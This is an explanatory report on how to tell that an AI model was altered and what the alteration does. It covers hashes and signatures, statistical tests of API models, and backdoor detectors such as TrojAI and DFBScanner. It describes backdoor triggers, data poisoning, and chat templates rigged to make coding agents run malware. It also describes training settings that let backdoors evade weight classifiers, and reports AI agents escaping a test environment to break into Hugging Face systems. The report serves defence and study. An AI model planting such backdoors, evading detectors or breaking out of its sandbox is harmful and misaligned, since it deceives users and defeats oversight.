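# Detecting that a model was altered and determining what the alteration does

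## Background: how a model can be altered and what can be asked about it

An AI model is a set of files that people copy, modify and pass on, so the copy someone runs may differ from the one its maker released. Many of the differences come from routine engineering, some are sabotage, and some are ownership marks the maker added. Anyone who receives a model can ask whether it differs from what it is supposed to be, and what the difference makes it do. Researchers have built tools for both questions, often in separate fields, and it is not obvious how much answering one helps answer the other.

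### Weights, training and poisoned data

This report mostly concerns language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. They differ mainly in their weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a neural network affects the next. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly over a very large number of examples until the output improves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad abilities but isn't specialised for any particular task. Fine-tuning is further training on more specific data, such as a large corpus of radiological images. It needs much less computing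 power, which is why many more people fine-tune models than pre-train them.

Microsoft described a language model as a combination of weights and the code that runs them when it announced a scanner for hidden behaviours, and noted that an attacker can tamper with either. Many models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Someone who edits the template can change the model's replies without changing its weights.

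An attacker can also change a model's weights without access to them by supplying some of its training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this by buying some of the web domains that a published dataset links to and replacing their content. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions.

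### How models reach their users

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access through an interface (an API), so that customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. This choice largely determines what an outside examiner can do. An API customer sees little besides the model's outputs, while someone who downloads the weights can inspect each number, change the weights, and publish the result.

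People alter models on a very large scale. Hugging Face, a leading public repository, held 3,273,389 models on 26 November 2026, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Many of them derive from other models there. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced these relationships among 1.86 million models and found sprawling families of fine-tuned ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also counts quantisation and merging as ways to derive a model. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and merging combines the weights of several models into one.

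Records of which model was made from which are poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) explains that the field for naming a model's parent is optional and that nobody verifies it, and cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. This is a problem for an examiner, who has to know what a model changed from to say that it has changed.

### Terms

An *alteration* is any difference between a model as received and the version it is supposed to be, regardless of who made it or why. Quantisation, for example, is an alteration because it changes numbers throughout the file, even though there is nothing deceptive about it. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a quantised copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with the original and got a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

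*Tampering* is a narrower term for an alteration made without the authority of the model's owner or the knowledge of its user. NIST's glossary defines it as "an intentional but unauthorized act resulting in the modification of a system", which separates intention from authority. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes three models with rigged chat templates. When a user typed "What is", the template inserted a false instruction that told any coding agent running on the model to download and run a script. By contrast, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counts more than 6,500 models under tags meaning that someone has removed the safety restrictions. Those models may well be dangerous, but anyone who downloads them can see from the label that they were changed.

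Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and trained the model to agree with the user instead. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the fine-tuned model answers Lima, but if the phrase comes before the question, it answers Quito. The *effect* of an alteration is what it makes the model do differently and on which inputs, such as agreeing with a wrong suggestion after that phrase. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on while the model otherwise acts normally. The *trigger* is whatever switches it on, which can be a phrase like "Quartz ledger:", a topic or a situation. When a backdoor of this design works, the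 model agrees with the wrong suggestion on nearly every triggered question, but its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, the same as before, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

A *payload* is data hidden inside a file, a text or a model's weights. (Khilar and others who study backdoors use the word for the misbehaviour itself, but here it means the hidden data.) Düzgün found a clear example in two models from an account called Mir2k. A Windows program that gives an outsider control of the computer was stored after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the software never reads when it loads a model. The extra bytes had no influence on the model's replies. Then, on 26 November 2026, the account rewrote both chat templates so that the model would begin its answers with a command for the user to run, and that command unpacked the program. Copies downloaded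 earlier contain the program without the template that sets it off. An examiner could correctly report that one of those copies contains extra bytes and that the model behaves normally, but the owner of the computer would still want to know that the bytes are a program for taking control of it.

A *watermark* is a mark deliberately placed in a model or its outputs so that someone can check the origin later. A company might train its model to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a competitor's product it suspects is a copy. The mechanism is much like a backdoor's, but the two differ in who put them there and why, which may not be clear from the weights.

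### Six questions

An examiner with a suspect model can ask the following, roughly in order:

1. Has the model changed from the version it is supposed to be?
2. Did someone intend the change?
3. Did that person have the authority to make it?
4. On which inputs does the change matter?
5. What does the model do differently on those inputs?
6. Who made the change?

An answer to the first question is a *presence finding*, which is evidence of an alteration that doesn't describe its effect. Answers to the fourth and fifth are *effect findings*, which are evidence of what a model does differently, whether or not anyone planted that behavior. The other three questions concern people more than the model. They belong with the presence findings because an examiner might be able to answer all three from an upload log, without running the model or knowing what it does.

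The second and third questions need separate answers. A watermark is both intended and authorised, but a fully authorised fine-tuning run may still leave a quirk that nobody wanted. Microsoft warns that "benign failures", as well as malice, can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Effects do provide some evidence of intention, since a model that writes insecure code only for one named company probably did not get that way by accident.

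It is also possible to answer the fourth or fifth question without the other. Khilar's method compares a suspect model's weights with those of its base and, without running the suspect, returns the fragment of text most likely to be part of a trigger. On the "Quartz ledger:" model, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. That is a strong hint about where to look, but someone still has to type the word to see what the model does. Conversely, a user who gets one bizarre reply and cannot reproduce it has seen what the model does but doesn't know what triggered it.

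Some examiners can build on what others have already found. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a file on another site, Ollama, had the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, as one of Düzgün's malicious models. The German outlet never downloaded the model, but it could warn readers about the effect because Düzgün had already worked that out on an identical file.

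### A firm and its coding model

Suppose a firm wants a coding assistant for its programmers. It chooses an open-weight coding model and, from a public repository, downloads a version that a third party has fine-tuned for the programming language the firm uses. The firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that has to decide whether and how to use the model. Before installing the model, an engineer checks it for alterations, and the result is positive.

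How much a positive result means depends first on what the engineer compared the model with. If it was the original base model, a positive result was certain, because fine-tuning changes weights and the firm chose this version for its fine-tuning. The result is informative only if the check looks for something that honest fine-tuning does not produce, or if the engineer compared the model with the exact file that the third party meant to publish.

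Detectors can also make mistakes, which their makers measure with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of models a detector should flag that it does flag. Khilar cites a scanner that caught 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors, a rate of about 88%. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered or harmless models that the detector flags. One version of Khilar's own test flagged two of six clean models, a rate of 33%, because their training settings differed from those of the models used for comparison.

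Correcting for the size of the weight changes brought that down to none of six, but six is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still clear six in a row about one time in twenty. Builders can also set a detector to flag fewer models and miss more bad ones. Bin Adil and Aamir do this on purpose with their tool for identifying a model's parent, because they regard a false accusation as the worst error it could make. The firm can't work out the odds that its own copy is bad from the false-alarm and miss rates alone, because those odds also depend on how common bad copies are. Düzgün found five in all of Hugging Face, but that scan looked for rigged templates and hidden bytes, so it is a poor guide to how many models have backdoors in their weights.

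If the alarm is genuine, the firm still does not know what caused it. It could be quantisation, a merge with another model that the publisher forgot to mention, or the publisher's watermark. It could be a hidden program like Mir2k's, which threatens the computer but does not affect the generated code. Or it could be a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, which NIST lists as a possible result of poisoning. In that case, the risk to the firm depends on the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds exploitable bugs only where it detects signs of American software, such as the naming styles of federal contractors, and adds them rarely enough to pass for the ordinary faults of AI-written code. The check would give the same positive result to a firm in Lisbon that might use such a model for years without harm and to a contractor in Virginia that could be shipping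 the bugs within a week.

The firm also does not know who planted the backdoor. The third party that published the model may have done so, or it may have inherited the backdoor from the base model, since NIST notes that backdoors in a pre-trained model can survive later fine-tuning. The backdoor could also have come from a dataset that the publisher took from the web in good faith.

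## Checks that show a change and nothing more

The firm's engineer can check most directly by comparing the downloaded file with the one its publisher meant to release. This can show almost beyond doubt whether the two differ, but not what a difference does. Customers of a paid interface have no file to compare, so they must use statistics to compare the model's outputs.

### Hashes and signatures

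SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code. The same bytes always give the same code, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same code. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code, in a pattern that looks random.

Suppose a faulty disk flips one bit of one weight in a downloaded model, and an attacker changes billions of weights in another copy to plant a backdoor. Both copies fail the check, and the two wrong codes look equally unlike the right one. Good hash functions are designed this way because, if similar files had similar codes, a forger could work towards a match step by step. As a result, nobody can tell from a wrong code how large the change was or where it fell.

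A model usually comes as several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each file, so a mismatch points to a particular file. But the GGUF format packs the weights and the chat template into a single file, so a hash mismatch can't distinguish a rewritten template from a damaged weight.

Publishing a hash beside the model has an obvious weakness, since someone who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature deals with this:

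1. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The publisher hashes every file and writes the manifest.
3. With the private key, the publisher computes a signature from the manifest.
4. The person who downloads the model hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.
5. With the public key, that person checks that the signature fits the manifest. Without the private key, a forger has no practical way to produce one that does.

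Private keys can leak, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes a way to avoid keeping one for long. The training software obtains a certificate that is tied to the identity of a developer or a computing job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log, which the company can monitor for insiders releasing models in its name. A valid signature identifies who vouched for the file, but if the check fails, the company can't tell from the failure who changed it.

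### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature detects only changes made after signing. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity more broadly, as the absence of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour, and they include modifications to the training data and to the machines that train and run the model. A secret modification counts even if it was authorized, so the definition covers a backdoor that the maker planted and hid from users, which the maker's signature would not reveal. The modification must also be able to compromise outputs or behaviour, so a mismatched hash alone can't show that a model has lost integrity in this sense.

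No hash could have caught the 2025 poisoning of DeepSeek R1. Pliny the Liberator's text created the vulnerability during training, so it was in the weights before there was a file to sign. Every faithful copy of R1 has both the correct hash and the vulnerability. Pliny knew about the change before knowing its effect, because the text had to be online before the training run and Pliny could try it on the model only afterwards. Someone starting from the finished weights would have had little evidence to work from. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a modification to ordinary code, whereas poisoned examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in it.

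An attacker can also compromise the software around a model without changing the weights the maker signed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists places where someone could hide a dormant instruction, including the chat template, the startup prompt, plug-ins, and the memory an agent keeps between sessions. In AgentPoison, an experiment Matsuoka cites, researchers planted malicious examples in the memory or reference documents of three kinds of agent. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on average with under 0.1% of the records poisoned. It involved no further training, so a hash of the weights would still have matched. Loading a model can be dangerous too, because Pickle files can run program code as they open.

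Sometimes it is enough to know whether a model changed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained tokens with permission to write to source code. According to Matsuoka, forensic checks found that no unauthorised file had gone out through the public models, datasets or packages. Hugging Face's users therefore didn't have to search for behaviours the agents might have planted, because the intrusion could not have affected models it did not change. If the checks had found a change, they would not have shown what it did.

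Large publishers have begun to sign their models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common signing format developed with the Open Source Security Foundation. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). The October 2025 release of the signing library, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, was still labelled "alpha".

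Signing helps less with a model like the firm's, because fine-tuning or quantising a model breaks its maker's signature. The firm would need a second signature from the third party and a trustworthy record linking the altered version to the base. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the two main formats for such records, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Sharif also found no production system that signs each output to tie it to a particular model version, so an API customer can check only the text that comes back.

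### Testing a model behind an interface

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. One sample comes from a trusted copy of the advertised model, such as open weights that the customer runs, and the other comes from the interface. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten replies per prompt from each source. Replies were limited to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

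The test compares two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. If *k* is that count, the distance between the two sources is:

(average *k* for two reference replies) + (average *k* for two interface replies) − 2 × (average *k* for one of each)

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no", and the reference model answers "yes" half the time while the interface answers "yes" 80% of the time. Two reference replies agree 50% of the time, two interface replies agree 68% of the time, and one of each agree 50% of the time. The distance is 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the interface also answered "yes" half the time, the distance would be zero.

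Samples vary by chance, so the distance is rarely exactly zero even when the interface serves the unaltered model. To estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce, the auditor can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups, compute the distance again and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original. If it falls below a limit chosen in advance, often 0.05, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

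The test had a median power (true positive rate) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, though it was much weaker against a mild reduction in precision to 16 bits. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when that data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess what the model was trained on, but the prompts that reveal a change may be unrelated to those where the change matters.

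Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (interfaces to one model from one provider) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, counting an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit model, so that providers weren't penalised for an ordinary choice of precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But distance only moderately predicted differences in performance. On a set of programming problems, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between pairs of sources, and some pairs that were far apart scored almost the same.

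In a later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test's power against quantisation of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' figures. Cai, Shi and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish quantised models' text from the originals', but these did no better than guessing. They discuss secure hardware that could prove which model had run, but providers would have to adopt it.

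*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers of well-known models. It used a fingerprinting tool, which sends set questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar, and 11 endpoints failed. One endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-7B itself. It scored nearly the same as the real GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions (42.93% against 44.61%), so a customer with science questions might hardly notice the swap. On competition mathematics it scored far worse (3.33% against 14.44%).

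The reverse also happened with three endpoints sold as Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. They answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 83.82% for the official service, but their fingerprints all matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues did not infer from the drop in accuracy that the model was different. They treat an endpoint as a possible substitution only if it matches another specific model, and even then they draw no conclusion about the operator's intent. When they set up honest and dishonest endpoints of their own, model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest cases and missed 18.67% of the substitutions, while the fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% and missed 5%.

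*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check cheap enough to run continuously. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. This could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers did not reply and two declined to give details.

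Only some interfaces reveal those probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and near zero the model nearly always picks the leading token. A slight change to the weights makes no visible difference when one token is clearly ahead, but almost any change breaks a tie, and a model that used to alternate between the two tokens settles on one. Three replies to one such prompt are not enough, because an unchanged model would give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. The method therefore combines five prompts.

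The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They could confidently explain one, because the provider, Together AI, had published a note that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The test result would have looked much the same after a small update.

Auditors can apply the same statistics to actions as well as text. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two agents choose each available tool in the same situations. With enough samples, this comparison will reveal any difference in those choices.

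### Innocent causes of a positive result

A provider may have quantised the model to save money, updated it, or added a watermark. The provider may also have changed the system prompt, the instructions that go before every conversation, or may send some requests to a different version when demand is high. New chips or a new version of the software that runs the model can also shift the outputs, even when the weights stay the same.

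Plain faults also belong on the list. Users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers in August 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). These looked like normal variation at first, but Anthropic eventually traced them to three bugs in its infrastructure, which at the peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes in products built on the model, one of which was a limit on the length of answers (InfoQ, 2026). Both times people noticed the effect before they found the change, the reverse of the DeepSeek case. The 2026 changes did not affect the API, so a customer who tested it for changes should have found none, even as programmers using the coding tool were getting worse results.

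Sabotage can look like an accident. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt three times in 2025, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that two of these changes were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A hash of the weights would have missed all three, since the system prompt is not part of the weights. A test of outputs might have detected them, but it could not have distinguished the bad update from the tampering.

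A more sensitive test doesn't remove this ambiguity. If a provider shares the random seed it used to generate a reply, an auditor can recompute the reply token by token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a method of this kind that identifies heavy quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The paper describes its own version as a tool for catching both attackers and bugs, because the method flags any departure from the expected computation.

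*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, instead allows for innocent causes in the test itself. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the interface's replies would be if that model had produced it. Each reply's score is its surprise minus the expected surprise, divided by the standard deviation. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor picks the temperature that best centres them. If the provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, a few replies will still have unusually high scores. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and raises an alarm only if the count is higher than honest use of the advertised model would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

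Allowing for this honest variation makes substitutions harder to detect. When *API-TAIL* calibrated two older tests, including model equality testing, on the same range of honest configurations, neither could detect a provider that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests. The new method caught such a provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, while flagging none of 26 honest endpoints more than 6.9% of the time. In one setting, however, it never detected the substitution. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and its replies were evidently not surprising enough to be flagged. A backdoored model that behaves normally until triggered could well pass for the same reason.

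## Backdoor detectors that flag a model without finding the trigger

Anyone who has a model's weights can search them for signs of a backdoor, even without an original to compare them with. Some detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, while others return only a verdict ("backdoored" or "clean") or a score for how suspicious the model looks. Researchers train most of this second kind on example models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, so the meaning of a score depends heavily on how the researchers made the examples.

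### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme to develop backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account of the programme. TrojAI addressed a situation much like the firm's, in which an organisation receives a finished model from someone else and has to decide whether to trust it without being able to see the training data.

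The test team, led by NIST, built 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks that sort malicious PDF files from harmless ones to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round of the competition covered one kind of task and normally had three sets of models. NIST published the training set so competing teams could build their detectors. It kept the test set on its own machines and ran the teams' software there with no internet connection. It held back the third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

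The programme wanted detection to be automatic, so it also used secrecy to stop people from working out the backdoors by inspecting the models' inputs and outputs. Teams submitted only a probability that each model had a backdoor, and they got no credit in the detection score for describing what the backdoor did.

NIST settled on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking, so a detector can do well on it and still give misleading probabilities. NIST had previously used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and gives 0.69 to a detector that answers "50%" every time (lower is better). In one malware round, a detector had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than answering "50%" every time.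 This matters to a deployer checking a single model, who has no other scores to rank it against and must rely on the probability itself.

### From weights to a score

A team from the research institute ICSI built a typical weight-analysis detector for TrojAI. It works as follows:

1. For each layer of a model, compute statistics of the weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread, along with measures of the layer's structure as a matrix.
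2. Do this for every model in the training set, and label each list of statistics "clean" or "backdoored".
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled lists. One common choice is a random forest, in which many small decision trees vote.
4. Compute the same statistics for a new model and let the classifier turn them into a probability.

The detector works without running the suspect model or having any of its data. Its AUC was 0.99 in two malware rounds and in a round of agents that navigate a grid, and 0.95 in a language round. It was much weaker on models that locate objects in pictures (0.75) and in the third malware round (0.72). In most rounds, checking all the models took less than an hour of computing in total.

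Another TrojAI method uses individual weights instead of summary statistics. It subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's, selects up to 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and fits a linear classifier to them. Its AUC was between 0.96 and 1.00 in four rounds, but only 0.52 in one object-detection round, compared with 0.93 for another detector.

This method has to handle the arbitrary order of the neurons in a layer. Anyone can rearrange them, along with their connections, without changing the model's behaviour. The rearranged file would still fail a hash check, and it would confuse a classifier that relies on finding a telltale weight in a fixed position. Models trained from different random starting points differ in much the same way. The researchers therefore tried sorting the weights by size first, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on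 small networks that read handwritten digits. But sorting discards the position of each weight, and on one set of image classifiers it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

A newer detector, DFBScanner, examines only the last layer of an image classifier. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, start from the way that layer chooses an answer. For each class *i*, such as "dog" or "lorry", it computes

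*z*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **f** + *b*ᵢ

where **f** is the list of features that the earlier layers extracted from the picture, **w**ᵢ is the list of weights for that class and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The class with the highest *z* wins. A backdoor has to make one class win whatever else is in the picture, so planting it tends to push up that class's weights or its constant. Sometimes it only changes the shape of their distribution, so DFBScanner combines several measures of how much each class stands out, then compares the result with the pattern in clean models.

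On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. If a platform scanned 100,000 classifiers, of which 100 had backdoors, it would flag about 97 of those 100 and 949 clean models at the same rates. Only about one in eleven flagged models would have a backdoor.

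DFBScanner also reports the class that stands out most as the backdoor's likely target. This is part of an effect finding, because the examiner learns what the model will answer but not which inputs will trigger that answer. DFBScanner can do this because an image classifier has a short list of answers, each with its own weights in the last layer. A coding model that writes insecure code has no single "insecure" answer whose weights could stand out.

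### Why large models are harder

The ICSI team found that detection got worse as models grew, even when the dataset and the trigger stayed the same. The team's explanation is that a large network can spread a backdoor over many slight weight changes, while a small one needs a few large changes. Spare capacity should matter as well as size. A backdoor is likely to cause a noticeable disturbance if the task uses nearly all of the network's capacity, but a huge network with an easy task has many spare weights that can hide it.

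Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result. A larger model yields more statistics, so a classifier needs more example models to learn from. Networks of different designs are also hard to compare. TrojAI usually provided few examples of large models. A 2021 round on classifying the sentiment of short texts had 1,656 training models, whereas two language-model rounds in 2024 had 11 and 12. Poor results on language models could therefore be partly due to a shortage of examples.

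Even so, the programme concludes overall that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set, and that in large models the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. This is more discouraging because TrojAI's language models should have been relatively easy to analyse. The test team made them by fine-tuning existing models, and Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis is much easier when the models share a known starting point.

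The firm could not rely on a detector built for other models, either. When NIST ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models, one team's entries did well on their own round and poorly on the other two. Another team's later entries did better across rounds. To train its own classifier, the firm would have to make many clean and backdoored versions of the coding model, which would cost far more than downloading it did.

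### Comparing a suspect with two pools of models

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs far fewer example models but requires knowing how the suspect model was supposed to be trained. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies the data and specifies the training procedure, then checks whether the company has added a backdoor. It can't just train its own copy and compare hashes, because two training runs rarely give identical weights even when the company follows the procedure.

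The backdoors in this scenario are "semantic", which means that a natural kind of input sets them off and the attacker doesn't have to add a pattern. For example, a model trained to recognise animals and vehicles might classify fruit as a horse. The method has five steps:

1. The authority trains 14 clean models with the agreed procedure, varying only the random seed. It also trains 14 poisoned ones, adding pictures of something unrelated to one class in each.
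2. It shows a set of pictures to the suspect and to a clean model. For each picture, it measures the angle between the two models' lists of class scores, using a quantity called cosine distance.
3. It takes the standard deviation of these distances over all the pictures as the distance between the two models.
4. It repeats this for every clean model. The median of the distances is the suspect's score.
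5. It flags the suspect if the score is above a threshold, which it chooses to separate its own clean and poisoned models as well as possible.

Berta and colleagues report results as Youden's *J*, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that catches 13 of 14 poisoned models and clears 13 of 14 clean ones scores 0.93 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.86.

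The score of 0.86 was for ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, when the authority used the collection's standard test pictures. The method separated the models perfectly when the authority ordered adversarial training, which makes a model resist tiny deliberate changes to its inputs. K-Arm, an established detector that searches for a small trigger, got 0.36 on the ordinary models and roughly zero on the others, probably because semantic backdoors have no small trigger to find. With only 28 models, the true *J* could be as low as 0.80 for the perfect result and 0.58 for the result of 0.86, at 95% confidence.

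A company that knows about the method can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. Berta and colleagues included such models in a harder test of 25 clean and 25 poisoned models. Even with a pool of 180 models to calibrate on, *J* was only 0.48 with the standard test pictures. It rose to 0.72 when the authority used pictures generated from the suspect itself. The method searches for pictures that the suspect confidently puts in a class even though they are unlike real members of that class. For one model with a fruit backdoor in its "horse" class, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. A person could have guessed the backdoor's effect from those pictures, but the detector uses them only to calculate a distance.

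The score measures how far a model is from what honest training produces, and the poisoned models only help to set the threshold. Berta and colleagues accept that the method could also flag a company that saved money by training for fewer rounds than promised, or one that carelessly ignored the instructions. They argue that this isn't necessarily a flaw, since the customer loses out either way. That is reasonable for an authority enforcing a contract, but a positive result would then be a presence finding. It would be evidence that the company did not deliver the model the authority ordered, and would not justify announcing that the company had planted a backdoor.

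The firm could use this method on its coding model only if the third party disclosed its training data and settings, because the firm needs them to produce the clean models that the score depends on.

### Changing how the attacker trains

TrojAI's test team varied the tasks, triggers and network designs, but for its language models it drew the training settings from typical ranges. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers choose such settings to make backdoors effective and quick to train. A real attacker has to train the model only once, so would be willing to train it for longer to avoid detection.

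The experiments used text classifiers with backdoors planted at three levels of training intensity. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples to which the attacker adds the trigger and a false label. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (the usual choice) | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the trigger works 70% of the time |
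| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors. Two search for a trigger, and the third is a weight classifier much like ICSI's, a random forest trained on layer statistics from 100 models, half of them backdoored with TrojAI's usual settings. On 140 of TrojAI's own sentiment models, the weight classifier flagged 69% of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. They then compared conservative, moderate and aggressive training across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations. Aggressive training also did so in 12, though not all the same ones.

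The weight classifier had some of the largest drops in detection rate. With RoBERTa-Large, a language model trained to recognise hate speech, it caught 100% of the moderately trained backdoors, 89% of the conservative ones and none of the aggressive ones. With Llama 3.2 1B, a small text-generating model, the figures were 77%, 17% and 7%.

On RoBERTa-Large, the classifier caught all the moderately trained models and none of the aggressively trained ones, even though the two kinds behaved almost identically. Both classified 95% of ordinary texts correctly, and the trigger worked every time. The classifier's score therefore can't have depended on the models' behavior. It didn't simply depend on how much the models had changed either, since Yan and colleagues found that aggressive training moves a model's weights much further from those of a clean model, and the classifier missed these more heavily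 altered models. It had learned to recognize moderately trained backdoors, which look different from aggressively trained ones.

Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the classifier's training examples. That should help with this evasion, though an attacker could look for other settings the examples don't cover. They measured the effect of training intensity only on backdoored models. An honest developer might train just as aggressively, and the experiment doesn't show whether a retrained classifier would flag that model too.

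### Altered, or harmful?

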